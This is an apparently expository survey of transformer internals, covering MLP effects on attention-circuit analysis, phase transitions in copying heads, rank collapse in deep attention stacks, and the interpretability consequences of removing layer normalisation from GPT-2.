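In a standard transformer, the first MLP acts before any second-layer head reads the stream. If the embedding at position j is eⱼ and the first-layer heads write hⱼ, the second layer reads

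eⱼ + hⱼ + m(eⱼ + hⱼ)

where m is the MLP. The tables that Elhage and colleagues read from their weights include the first two terms. Applied unchanged to a model with MLPs, they leave out the third.

Omitting the MLP can make a real connection look absent. Suppose the MLP subtracts the copied vector p_A and writes the same information in another direction, which the induction head's keys read. The product W_QK² W_OV¹ would then be close to zero on the diagonal, although the head matches tokens perfectly. The table can also show a connection that doesn't exist, because the MLP may erase a vector that the head appears to read. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, as erasing would require, but they suggest only that these neurons might erase information.

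An MLP can also add information that no table of token pairs contains. Let a be 1 if the current token is "York" and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the copy head has written "New" there and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only for "New York". A later head can use this neuron's output to attend to "New York" but not to "New Jersey" or "Duke of York". Without the MLP, that head's score would be the sum of a term for "York" and a term for "New", so either word alone would also raise it. Elhage and colleagues saw early neurons in their models that often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

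Part of the error is easy to repair. If the first MLP responds mainly to the current token, one can correct the table by running each vocabulary token's embedding through that MLP and using eⱼ + m(eⱼ) in place of eⱼ. This does not help with the "New York" neuron, which responds both to the token and to what a head has written at that position. The size of the remaining error depends on the model, and one can measure it by comparing the scores the corrected table predicts with the scores the heads compute on text.

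### An MLP neuron as an attention head

In *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, Huben and Morris (2023) prove that a softmax attention head can implement an MLP neuron, so one can convert a complete transformer into an attention-only one. This is one reply to the objection that attention-only models leave out too much.

Their proof uses the activation function SiLU(u) = u·σ(u). Let u be the number that a neuron computes from the vector at its position, before the activation function. The equivalent head may attend to only two tokens, the current one and an extra "bias" token. It gives the current token a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −u, so the weight on the current token is

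1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) = σ(u)

The current token's value is u, and the bias token, which works like an attention sink, has value 0, so the output is u·σ(u), the same as the neuron's. For u = 2, the current token's attention weight is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. For u = −2, the weight is 0.12 and the output is −0.24.

Other common activation functions need an approximation. The function k⁻¹SiLU(ku) differs from ReLU by at most 0.28/k, so increasing k makes the error arbitrarily small. With k = 1.702, it matches GeLU, which many language models use, to within about 0.02.

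Converting an MLP into attention heads takes one head per neuron. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. With MLPs of the usual width, four times that of the stream, each layer would gain 3,072 heads. These heads also need a mask that hides every token except the current one and the bias token. Huben and Morris show that ordinary heads can imitate any such mask to arbitrary accuracy by using very large scores, but every position must then have its own index as a separate coordinate. They expect such a model to train poorly. The proof for a whole transformer also assumes that layer normalisation leaves the added coordinate unchanged, which standard layer normalisation would not do.

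Huben and Morris hoped to make MLPs accessible to the methods that work on attention-only models, but the theorem helps less with this than it may seem to. If one records the converted model's attention weights and holds them fixed, the rest is linear, as Elhage and colleagues found for ordinary heads. But the fixed weights now include a factor σ(u) for every neuron at every position, and one could get the same linear model by recording and fixing those factors in the original MLP. The hard part of understanding an MLP is explaining why a neuron is active on some texts and not on others. Converting a neuron into an attention head does not change what it responds to, and in a February 2023 summary of later research, Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, cited evidence that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things.

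The theorem is also about what weights can represent, so it gives no reason to expect an attention-only transformer with a dozen heads per layer, trained on text, to behave like one with MLPs.

### Softmax and linear heads on a copying task

Theorists have studied the copy head because all later steps depend on it. The regression models that predicted a simulated system also needed a first layer that copied each state forward. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) isolated the copying step in *Phase Transitions in Attention* and compared how linear and softmax heads learn it.

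Their main experiments used sequences of 25 tokens, each drawn at random from five symbols. A model with one layer and one head had to output the preceding token at every position except the first, where the target was the last token of the sequence. They trained separate models on different numbers of sequences, from 1 to 800.

Lavie and colleagues describe each trained head by two numbers, which physicists call order parameters. They write the matrix of attention weights as

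G = c₁ · (uniform pattern)/L + c_G · (previous-token pattern)/√L

where L is the length of the sequence. The uniform pattern has a 1 in every entry, and the previous-token pattern has a 1 only where a position attends to the one before it. The divisors give both patterns the same overall size. A head with large c₁ and small c_G pools the whole sequence and can only tell how often each symbol occurs. A head with large c_G copies.

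Their theory identifies the most probable values of c₁ and c_G given the training data and a preference for small weights, the same preference that weight decay creates in ordinary training. This preference dominates when there are few training sequences, and fitting the targets counts for more as the number of sequences grows.

| Training sequences | Linear head | Softmax head |
| --- | --- | --- |
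| 20 | Contributes almost nothing | Attends equally to all tokens |
| 100 | Attends equally to all tokens | Attends equally to all tokens |
| 300 | Starts to favour the previous token | Switches to the previous token at about this point |
| 800 | Attends mainly to the previous token | Attends mainly to the previous token |

The linear head first goes through a second-order phase transition, in which c₁ starts to grow continuously from zero at a definite point. In theory this happens at about 23 sequences, but Lavie and colleagues report it at about 100 in their experiments. The previous-token pattern then gradually replaces the uniform one, around 322 sequences in theory. The softmax head instead has a first-order transition at about 300 sequences, where the most probable solution jumps from near-uniform attention to copying and the loss drops abruptly.

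The softmax head has no separate pooling stage because it divides by the sum. Its weights must add up to one, so c₁ is no longer free, and a head whose scores are all zero already attends equally to every token. A linear head whose scores are all zero outputs nothing, so it has to learn to pool. A kernelized head also divides by the sum, so it would presumably skip that stage too, but Lavie and colleagues did not test one.

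The exponential in softmax helps explain the jump. In a sequence of 25 tokens, equal scores give the previous token 4% of the attention. Raising its score by 1 increases this to 10%, by 3 to 46% and by 5 to 86%. In the theory, the penalty for large model weights grows with the square of this lead in score. A small lead therefore brings little benefit, while a large one can bring enough to outweigh the penalty, which results in two separate solutions. As the data increase, the copying solution improves until it is better than the other, and the head switches to it without passing through the leads in between. In a linear head, attention rises in proportion to the score, so no such gap separates the solutions.

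According to the approximate formulas in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, a linear head needs more sequences than a softmax head to begin copying, and the gap grows with sequence length. It needs about 1.3 times as many at length 25 and about 2.2 times as many at length 1,000, with the vocabulary and the other scaled settings unchanged.

To check the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten models with Adam for each number of sequences. The measured order parameters followed the predictions closely for both kinds of head. All softmax runs reached the best solution, but some linear runs got stuck in worse ones, and they excluded these runs. They selected runs by loss, not by agreement with the theory, so the selection did not create the match, but the linear curve describes only successful runs. They also sampled solutions with a noisy version of gradient descent, starting from the weights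 Adam had found, so this second check is not fully independent. Its results were similar, except that the linear heads fluctuated more around the change from pooling to copying.

The set-up differs in several ways from the one in which Olsson and colleagues saw an abrupt change in language models. Each point is a finished model, plotted against the number of training sequences, while Olsson and colleagues followed single models over time. The copying task also gives the head the right answer at every position, whereas a language model learns to copy only because a later head can use the result. Finally, a theory of the best solution does not predict how long a network may stay in the old solution after the new one has become better.

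The theory merges the query and key matrices into one. Lavie and colleagues show that separate matrices give the same preference over attention patterns as long as the model is much wider than the sequence is long. Their models met this condition, with 10,000 dimensions for 25 tokens, but language models often process texts with many more tokens than they have dimensions. The result also applies only to the best solution, not to how training reaches it, which merging can change. In the regression experiments with linear heads, merging the matrices replaced a series of plateaus in the loss with a single drop.

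Lavie and colleagues argue that fluctuations grow before a second-order transition, so someone tracking a linear head might see the change coming, but that a first-order transition gives no such warning. This would make the onset of copying in softmax models "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". That is too strong as a general statement, because their own formula predicts the onset from the length, the vocabulary and the noise level. But nobody has such a formula for a language model, so a researcher who used linear heads to study whether new abilities can be predicted would find a warning sign that softmax heads may not show.

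### How training finds both layers

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) cover what the one-layer task leaves out. They prove that gradient descent finds a complete induction circuit in a simplified two-layer attention-only transformer with softmax, even though the first layer gets no direct supervision on what to copy.

The sequences come from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the previous token. Every sequence has its own transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the context. The ideal strategy is a slightly more general induction head. If B followed A once and C followed A once, the model should give each a probability of one half after the next A. The head therefore attends equally to every token that came after an A.

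In the proof, the first layer learns to attend to the preceding token because of the gradient at the start of training. The gradient for attention from one position to another depends on how much information the two tokens carry about each other. In a Markov chain, a token's immediate predecessor carries the most information about it, because earlier tokens affect it only through the tokens in between. For example, in a two-symbol chain that repeats the last symbol with probability 0.9, a token's χ² mutual information (the measure Nichani and colleagues use) is 0.64 with its predecessor, 0.41 with the token two back and 0.26 with the token three back. Attention to the predecessor therefore has the largest gradient, and it grows.

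The argument also works for other patterns of dependence if each token depends on at most one earlier token and the pattern is the same in all sequences. In one experiment, with ten symbols and 20 positions, every second token depended on the one before it, as a label depends on its input in a regression prompt. The trained first layer reproduced this pattern, and the second layer matched tokens as an induction head does. If a token depends on several earlier ones, a model can divide those earlier tokens among several first-layer heads, and trained models did so.

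Nichani and colleagues rearrange the model to make this tractable. Each head appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, and a single matrix replaces the query and key matrices. They show that the rearranged model can compute the same functions as an ordinary attention-only transformer, though the two may train differently.

Other analyses simplify the model further. Edelman and colleagues, who studied the same Markov task, analysed two gradient steps in a simplified linear transformer with only two symbols. In their experiments, two-layer transformers first ignore the context, then use the frequencies of single tokens and finally use pairs. Lavie and colleagues see the same order in their linear heads, although there it appears as the amount of data grows. Musat and colleagues calculated that when a simplified two-layer linear transformer forms an induction head, one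 stage takes time proportional to the sequence length and another takes time proportional to its square. As Lavie and colleagues point out, one cannot tell from such timescales whether a stage begins with a jump or a smooth change.

The theorem of Nichani and colleagues keeps the softmax, so that objection does not apply, but it still describes a model without MLPs. It also assumes that the context is much longer than the list of symbols, so that every symbol occurs many times. In ordinary text, the vocabulary is usually larger than the context, with perhaps 50,000 tokens, and many words occur only once or twice in a document, so an induction head in a language model often has only one earlier example to use. Bietti and colleagues studied a task closer to that case, with a vocabulary much larger than the context, but their argument that a few gradient steps produce the circuit is heuristic.

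## Loss of rank in deep stacks of attention alone

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that a deep stack of softmax attention layers without MLPs or skip connections can make the vectors at all positions almost identical, so that later layers cannot distinguish the tokens. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. The attention-only transformers of Elhage and colleagues keep the skip connections, which make up the residual stream, so the theorem does not apply to them.

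### Why the distance between tokens is cubed

If the token vectors are the rows of a matrix, its rank is the number of independent directions among them. The rank is one if all rows are multiples of a single vector. Dong and colleagues subtract from every row the common vector that leaves the smallest remainder, and they call the size r of that remainder the distance from rank one. This distance is zero only if all tokens are identical, which is a stricter condition than having rank one.

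Averaging with positive weights reduces the distance between tokens. Suppose two tokens are the numbers 0 and 1, and each gives 80% of its attention to itself and 20% to the other. They become 0.2 and 0.8 after one layer, then 0.32 and 0.68 after two, so each layer multiplies the gap by 0.6. A value matrix can widen the gap again, but if its size is fixed, enough averaging overcomes it.

In a softmax head, the weights also become more alike as the tokens approach each other, which speeds up the collapse. Write each token as a shared vector x plus a deviation Rᵢ, and let W be the QK matrix. The score that token i gives token j is then

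xᵀWx + RᵢᵀWx + xᵀWRⱼ + RᵢᵀWRⱼ

The first two terms are the same for every j, so the softmax cancels them. The third is the same for every i. Only the last term, whose size is proportional to r², makes different positions attend differently. The attention weights at two positions therefore differ by order r². These differences multiply deviations of order r, so the outputs differ by order r³.

For L layers with one head each, the theorem states that

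r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r₀^(3^L)

Here c = 4β/√D, and β limits the combined size of each layer's QK and value matrices. If c = 1 and the distance starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007 after one, two and three layers. The bound falls doubly exponentially because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

The bound shrinks only if c·r₀² is below 1, which requires small weights or tokens that are already close. Dong and colleagues call the bound pessimistic because they saw collapse far outside this range. But the condition matters in some cases. For example, if two tokens are at +t and −t and all matrices equal 1, one softmax layer changes t to t·tanh(t²), which is close to t³ when t is small and close to t when t is large.

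| Layers | Cubic rule from 0.5 | Two tokens from 0.5 | Two tokens from 1 | Two tokens from 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.762 | 3.000 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.398 | 3.000 |
| 3 | 0.000000007 | 0.000000006 | 0.063 | 3.000 |

The pair that starts at ±3 also collapses eventually, but only after about a million layers, because each token attends almost entirely to itself.

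### Skip connections

With skip connections, the output is a sum over paths, each of which either passes through a head or skips it at every layer. One path skips every head and leaves the input tokens unchanged. Dong and colleagues use this path to prove that, for infinitely many choices of weights, the distance r does not shrink at any depth. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, so the network returns its input. They leave a more informative lower bound as an open problem.

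Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, shows more generally that if the rank is below its maximum, adding an attention layer's output to its input raises the rank for almost every input. But exact rank is a weak measure, since a matrix can have full rank even if its rows differ by only a millionth.

Tokens can in fact align despite skip connections. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, analysed networks with random initial weights, where attention is nearly uniform. Each layer then adds almost the same vector at every position. The differences between tokens survive, but the part they share keeps growing. If n tokens start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, the formulas in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* give an average correlation after L layers of

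(2^L − 1) / (2^L − 1 + n)

For 128 tokens, the correlation is 0.50 after 7 layers and 0.97 after 12. Multiplying each layer's output by 1/√L before adding it keeps the correlation at about 0.01 after 12 layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also keeps the correlation below 1, according to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024).

Alignment slows training because a head that averages identical vectors gives the same output wherever it attends. The gradients for its query and key matrices then vanish, so it cannot learn where to attend. Noci and colleagues found that deeper translation models had more trouble escaping this state. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that rank also falls as the number of tokens grows, even in a single softmax layer with random weights.

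Cirrincione also cites a preprint arguing that skip connections prevent collapse only if the weights are large. It shows that if the query, key and value matrices are limited to a small size η, a single layer can reproduce the whole stack's output with an error proportional to η. This result is weaker than it sounds because, with value matrices that small, each layer changes its input only by an amount proportional to η. For a fixed depth, a network that returns its input unchanged therefore also meets the bound. The result does show that tokens can stay distinct while the attention layers contribute almost nothing.

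The pair at ±3 is better evidence that large scores slow rank collapse, but very large scores cause a different problem. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes entropy collapse, in which large initial query and key weights concentrate attention on too few tokens. It also derives how to choose the weights and the strength of the skip connections to avoid both rank collapse and entropy collapse.

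### MLPs

An MLP acts on each position separately, so it gives identical outputs for identical inputs and cannot undo a complete collapse. But it can magnify differences that remain. In the bound of Dong and colleagues, an MLP multiplies c by λ, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference. A larger λ weakens the upper bound on r, which allows for a slower collapse but does not prove that one occurs.

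MLPs can even add to the loss of rank. *Transforming Rank* (2026) finds that gradients lose rank as they pass through many MLP layers, and that skip connections restore it.

### Layer normalisation

Dong and colleagues also claimed that layer normalisation plays no role in preventing collapse. They argued that one can absorb its scaling factors into the value matrix, which cannot raise the rank. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, found an error in this step. Layer normalisation rescales each token by its own factor, so a value matrix, which applies the same map to every token, cannot absorb these factors.

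They then built a counterexample with two tokens in two dimensions. The first token attends only to itself, and the second divides its attention equally between the two. The value matrix maps (x, y) to (x, y + wx). With w = 2, suppose the first token has settled at (0, 1) and the second is at (−0.5, −0.866). The value matrix maps their average, (−0.25, 0.067), to (−0.25, −0.433), which points in the same direction as the second token but is half as long. Layer normalisation doubles its length, so the second token returns to where it was, 150 degrees from the first.

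Wu and colleagues also prove that, even with normalisation, tokens still collapse if all value matrices are orthogonal (rotations or reflections) and the starting tokens meet some mild conditions. For some other value matrices, they prove that there are arrangements of every possible rank that further layers leave unchanged, but not that tokens converge to any particular one. In their simulations, these arrangements were stable in certain directions, though only from a fairly small range of starting points. In a version of BERT with random weights and no skip connections or MLPs, adding layer normalisation kept the distance r well above zero.

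### Causal masks

The original proof assumes that every token attends to every other, as in BERT, but GPT models use causal masks. Wu and colleagues show that collapse still occurs under any mask that lets some token influence all the others, directly or through several layers, as long as the weights stay bounded. Under a causal mask, the first token influences all the others.

Under a causal mask, the bound on rank collapse is exponential rather than doubly exponential, and a two-token example shows why a faster rate cannot be expected. The first token can only attend to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1. As the second token approaches the first, its weights on the two tokens each approach one half. Because the two positions never use the same weights, the gap between them only halves at each layer and is about a thousandth of its original size after ten layers. The cubic rate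 therefore does not carry over to GPT-style models, which use causal masks. Masks that limit attention to nearby tokens slow the collapse further, as does sharper attention. Attention sinks may also slow the mixing in trained models.

### Clusters on a sphere

Related work treats tokens as particles that move on a sphere as they pass through the layers. Layer normalisation keeps them on the sphere, and skip connections make each layer a small step. The theory treats these steps as continuous motion. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski et al., 2023) shows that in three or more dimensions, tokens gather into a cluster however sharp the attention is. It proves that they do so exponentially fast when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

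In these results, tokens collapse even with skip connections and normalisation, but this depends on strong assumptions. Every layer has the same weights, there is no mask, and the value matrix is the identity, so tokens only attract each other. The value matrix in the two-token counterexample above makes the tokens repel each other instead. Another paper from the same group, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), also uses the same weights in every layer and finds that the tokens' final arrangement depends on the value matrix's eigenvalues.

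The theorems also describe the limit of infinite depth. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews results showing that tokens can spend a long time in several separate clusters before merging into one, like the pair at ±3. In an idealised model with very many tokens and dimensions, *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds that diffuse attention leads to full collapse, while sharper attention can sustain many clusters permanently. A language model with a hundred layers might therefore never come close to forming a single cluster.

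### Linear heads lose rank differently

The averaging argument fails for linear heads, whose weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Without a mask, a normalised linear head computes

oᵢ = M xᵢ, where M = (1/n) W_V (Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ) W_KᵀW_Q

It applies the same matrix M to every token. If M is invertible, different tokens stay different at any depth.

The tokens may still come close to rank one. With identity matrices for W_Q, W_K and W_V, one linear layer turns the tokens (2, 1) and (−2, 1) into (8, 1) and (−8, 1), and a second turns them into (512, 1) and (−512, 1). Each layer cubes the ratio of the first coordinate to the second, so the token matrix quickly becomes almost rank one, but the tokens end up pointing in nearly opposite directions. A softmax stack with the same matrices would bring both to (0, 1) after roughly a hundred layers. A study of collapse in linear heads could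 therefore find a similar rate but would get the final state wrong.

Kernelized heads with positive weights do average, so the original argument applies better to them. Dong and colleagues expect them to collapse faster than softmax heads because their attention matrices have low rank, but did not test this. Related problems occur outside attention. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) extends the theory to state space models, a family of recurrent networks.

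### Rank and similarity in trained models

Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models. All three rapidly lost rank, even with their MLPs in place. The test may understate how well MLPs can prevent this, because removing the skip connections gave them inputs very different from those in training.

Intact models do not collapse completely. Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The token vectors kept full rank in every layer, and their smallest singular value stayed well above zero. But the cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth. In GPT-2 Medium, *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found that the vectors of some tokens all pointed in the same direction, while those of other tokens did not.

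Newer models show a similar trend. *ShiftRAG* (2026) found that the covariance between different tokens' vectors generally rose with depth in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The effective rank, which counts directions weighted by how much each contributes, fell or stayed low in the deeper layers.

These measurements show alignment, but not a loss of the information that distinguishes tokens. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, yet a later layer can tell them apart by ignoring the first entry. *KiteNorm* (2026) reports that different measures of collapse behave similarly in practice, but in the four models of Wu and colleagues, similarity rose while the rank stayed full. The measurements also do not isolate the effect of attention, because MLPs write to the same vectors.

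### Explanation and error

Experiments that change the skip connections are better evidence for the theorem's main lesson. In *Force without transmission* (2026), trained networks of about 10 million parameters collapsed when the skip connections became weaker. Neither stronger weight decay nor larger initial weights caused collapse while those connections were intact. Restoring the connections brought the rank back, but the loss did not return to the level of a healthy network.

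Modifying attention to keep the tokens distinct can also counter the loss of rank. *Cutting the Skip* (2025) describes an earlier team that trained transformers this way, without skip connections.

Dong and colleagues stated the conditions of their theorem clearly. The theorem helps explain why real transformers need something that keeps tokens apart, but it is a poor guide to how fast tokens align in a GPT model, which has both skip connections and a causal mask. Their mistaken claim about layer normalisation misled Noci and colleagues, who cited it as their reason for leaving normalisation out of their own analysis. Cirrincione misreports MLPs as the remedy that Dong and colleagues proposed, although the original paper gives the main role to skip connections.

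## Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2

Layer normalisation scales each position's vector by a separate factor, which also makes it hard to trace how a trained model arrives at a prediction. Interpretability researchers have usually treated this factor as a constant or studied small models trained without layer normalisation. Since 2024, they have also fine-tuned GPT-2 (2019) to work without it.

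### One scale for every component

For a residual-stream vector x, layer normalisation computes

γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. GPT-2 does this before every attention layer and every MLP, and once more before the output matrix. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean.

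Most of this is linear, so one can move it into the neighbouring matrices without changing the model's output. Write n for (x − μ)/σ, and suppose the next layer multiplies by W and adds b. Then

W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n + (Wβ + b)

which is again a matrix and a constant. Subtracting the mean only deletes one direction of the residual stream, and the weights can absorb that too. Researchers call this folding.

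Folding does not remove the division by σ, which depends on everything that earlier components wrote. A head that writes to the stream therefore also rescales what every other component wrote. The usual workaround is to freeze the scale by recording σ on a given text and treating it as a constant. The contributions then add up exactly for that text, but they no longer show what the model would do if one of them were absent.

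### Two components and one logit

Direct logit attribution holds the final layer normalisation scale fixed at its recorded value. It divides a head's output vector by this scale and multiplies it by the output matrix to get the head's share of each logit.

Suppose component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4). Simplify normalisation to dividing their sum by its length, and let a token's logit be 5 times the first entry of the result plus 5 times the second. The sum (3, 4) has length 5, so A contributes 5·3/5 = 3 to the logit and B contributes 5·4/5 = 4.

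| Components present | Length | A's share | B's share | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| A only | 3 | 5 | none | 5 |
| B only | 4 | none | 5 | 5 |

B's share of the logit was 4, but removing B lowers the logit by only 2 because A's share rises from 3 to 5. A's output vector is unchanged, but its share rises because the scale falls. If the scale were frozen at 5, removing B would lower the logit by 4.

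Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The shares divide up the logit the model produced. The drops of 2 and 2 measure the effect of removing each component, and they do not add up to 7.

### Self-repair through rescaling

Researchers often ablate a head, removing or replacing its output, to see how much the model depends on it. In language models, the logit of the correct token often falls by less than the head's direct contribution, as if later layers had made up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured it in several open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B, mostly by replacing one head's output with that head's output on unrelated text.

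They had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair, but normalisation did part of it. If S is the final scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's share

In the example above, removing B gives (5/3 − 1)·7 − (5/3)·4 = −2. The first term is the repair, which is positive when ablation shortens the vector. This is likely when the head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream.

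Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, on the 2% of tokens where the head's share was largest. Replacing the head's output shortened the vector on 91% of these tokens, and setting the output to zero shortened it on all of them. A small change in length can matter. Suppose a head's share is 0.5, the logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling then raises the existing logit by 0.3 and removing the head's share subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

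Rushing and Nanda's figure for this effect is around 30%, but their results and summary use different baselines. In the results, rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's share. In the summary, it accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount unless the repair is complete. They also limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, so noise around zero would by itself produce a positive average. They advise treating the number as a sign that the effect exists.

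Some of the remaining repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and do so less when the head is missing. But zeroing the output of one head in Pythia-160M's last layer, where only the final normalisation could respond, sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head contributed positively to it. Without accounting for the normalisation, a reader would conclude that the head had worked against the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation scale during ablations, or at least not setting outputs to zero.

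### Neurons that act through the scale

Suppose a third component, C, writes 12 into a third entry of the vector, which has zero weight in the output matrix. The length rises from 5 to 13, and the logit falls from 7 to 2.7. If the only other candidate token has a logit of 0, the probability the model assigns to the first token drops from 99.9% to 94%. Direct logit attribution still gives C a share of zero.

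In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons like this in the last MLP of GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and several other models. These neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely into directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Stolfo and colleagues fixed the activation of each of six neurons at its average and measured the change in loss, once with the normalisation scale free to vary and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

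These neurons lower the model's confidence, for instance when induction heads predict that a repeated passage will continue. Earlier researchers had noticed the neurons' large weights, and one team guessed that the neurons added a constant bias to the residual stream. Freezing the final layer normalisation scale therefore hid a real mechanism.

The error from freezing a scale depends on what one measures. The final scale multiplies all logits equally, so it can change the model's confidence but not the order of the candidates. If the logits of two candidate tokens differ by 1, a 2% change of scale changes that difference by only 0.02. The same change moved a single logit of 15 by 0.3, more than half of the head's share. Studies that compare two close candidates can therefore usually ignore the final scale, but studies that measure confidence have to account for it.

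Inside the network, the scale at the current position multiplies all of a head's scores equally, which makes its attention sharper or flatter. The scale at an attended position matters more because it changes one token's score relative to the others. If an earlier layer doubles the length of a token's vector without changing the part that the head uses, the token's score halves, and another token may then have the highest score.

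Theories of position bias show how leaving out layer normalisation could matter. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that causal masks bias deep networks towards early tokens. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), other work shows that layer normalisation makes second-layer scores favour recent tokens. An analysis without normalisation would miss this second effect. The two results are compatible because the first concerns influence that accumulates over many layers and the second concerns the scores in a single layer.

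### Removing normalisation by fine-tuning

A language model without normalisation would avoid these problems. Training one from scratch had worked only for very small models, so Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, started from the pretrained GPT-2 small. He replaced σ with a constant equal to its average over some sample text. This is cruder than freezing the recorded scale, because all positions in all texts share one number.

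Replacing every σ at once ruined the model beyond recovery, so Heimersheim removed the normalisations one at a time and fine-tuned the model between removals. He started with those before the MLPs, continued with the inputs to queries and keys, then the inputs to values, and finished with the one before the output matrix. The first position and the end-of-text token have much larger σ than other tokens, so he gave them a separate constant until the end. The procedure used about 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and took two hours on one GPU.

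His best model reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, against 2.966 for a GPT-2 small that he fine-tuned in the same way but with normalisation. On The Pile, a more varied dataset, the losses were 2.900 without normalisation and 2.850 with it. He roughly estimated that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would also raise the loss by 0.05.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. An early version of their procedure worked on GPT-2 small but failed on larger models. They then added a penalty to the training loss that pushes σ towards the same value at every position. The table compares the resulting models with ones they fine-tuned for the same number of steps without removing layer normalisation. The filtered Pile leaves out texts with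 tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters.

| Model | OpenWebText, with | OpenWebText, without | Filtered Pile, with | Filtered Pile, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The gaps are small, but longer fine-tuning did not close them. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 with normalisation. Its median loss was ordinary, and 99.9% of tokens had losses below about 50, so the remaining 0.1% must have averaged more than 100,000. Final normalisation prevents such losses by fixing the length of the vector that enters the output matrix, which limits the size of every logit.

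### What became exact

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the actual effect of subtracting a head's output from the final vector and normalising again. In the original GPT-2 small, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect. (In the example with A and B, the same measure is 75%.) Without normalisation the discrepancy was zero, as it must be algebraically. The 49% may overstate the problem for other kinds of ablation, since Rushing and Nanda found that subtracting an output entirely changes the scale most.

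Removing layer normalisation did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching. Activation patching runs a model on two prompts and copies an internal vector from one run into the other to see how the prediction changes. It needs a separate run for every vector, whereas attribution patching estimates all the changes at once. Researchers had suspected that normalisation caused many of the errors in these estimates. Baroni and colleagues tested 480 prompts in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and found the estimates no more accurate without normalisation. A post about *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* names softmax and the MLPs as examples of what must still limit the method. Removing normalisation thus makes the path from a softmax head's output to the logits linear, but the path through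 a later head's attention weights remains as hard to approximate as before.

### How the altered models differ

GPT-2 can work without layer normalisation after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning may have led the model to perform the function of normalisation in another way or to stop performing it. Baroni and colleagues found signs of both. Heimersheim's argument that freezing the normalisation scale probably does not hide important behaviour, because GPT-2 can work without normalisation, therefore does not follow.

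In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues fixed each of the three main confidence neurons at its average activation. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without layer normalisation, where these neurons can no longer change any scale. The model without layer normalisation was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues suspect that the neurons explain only part of the overconfidence.

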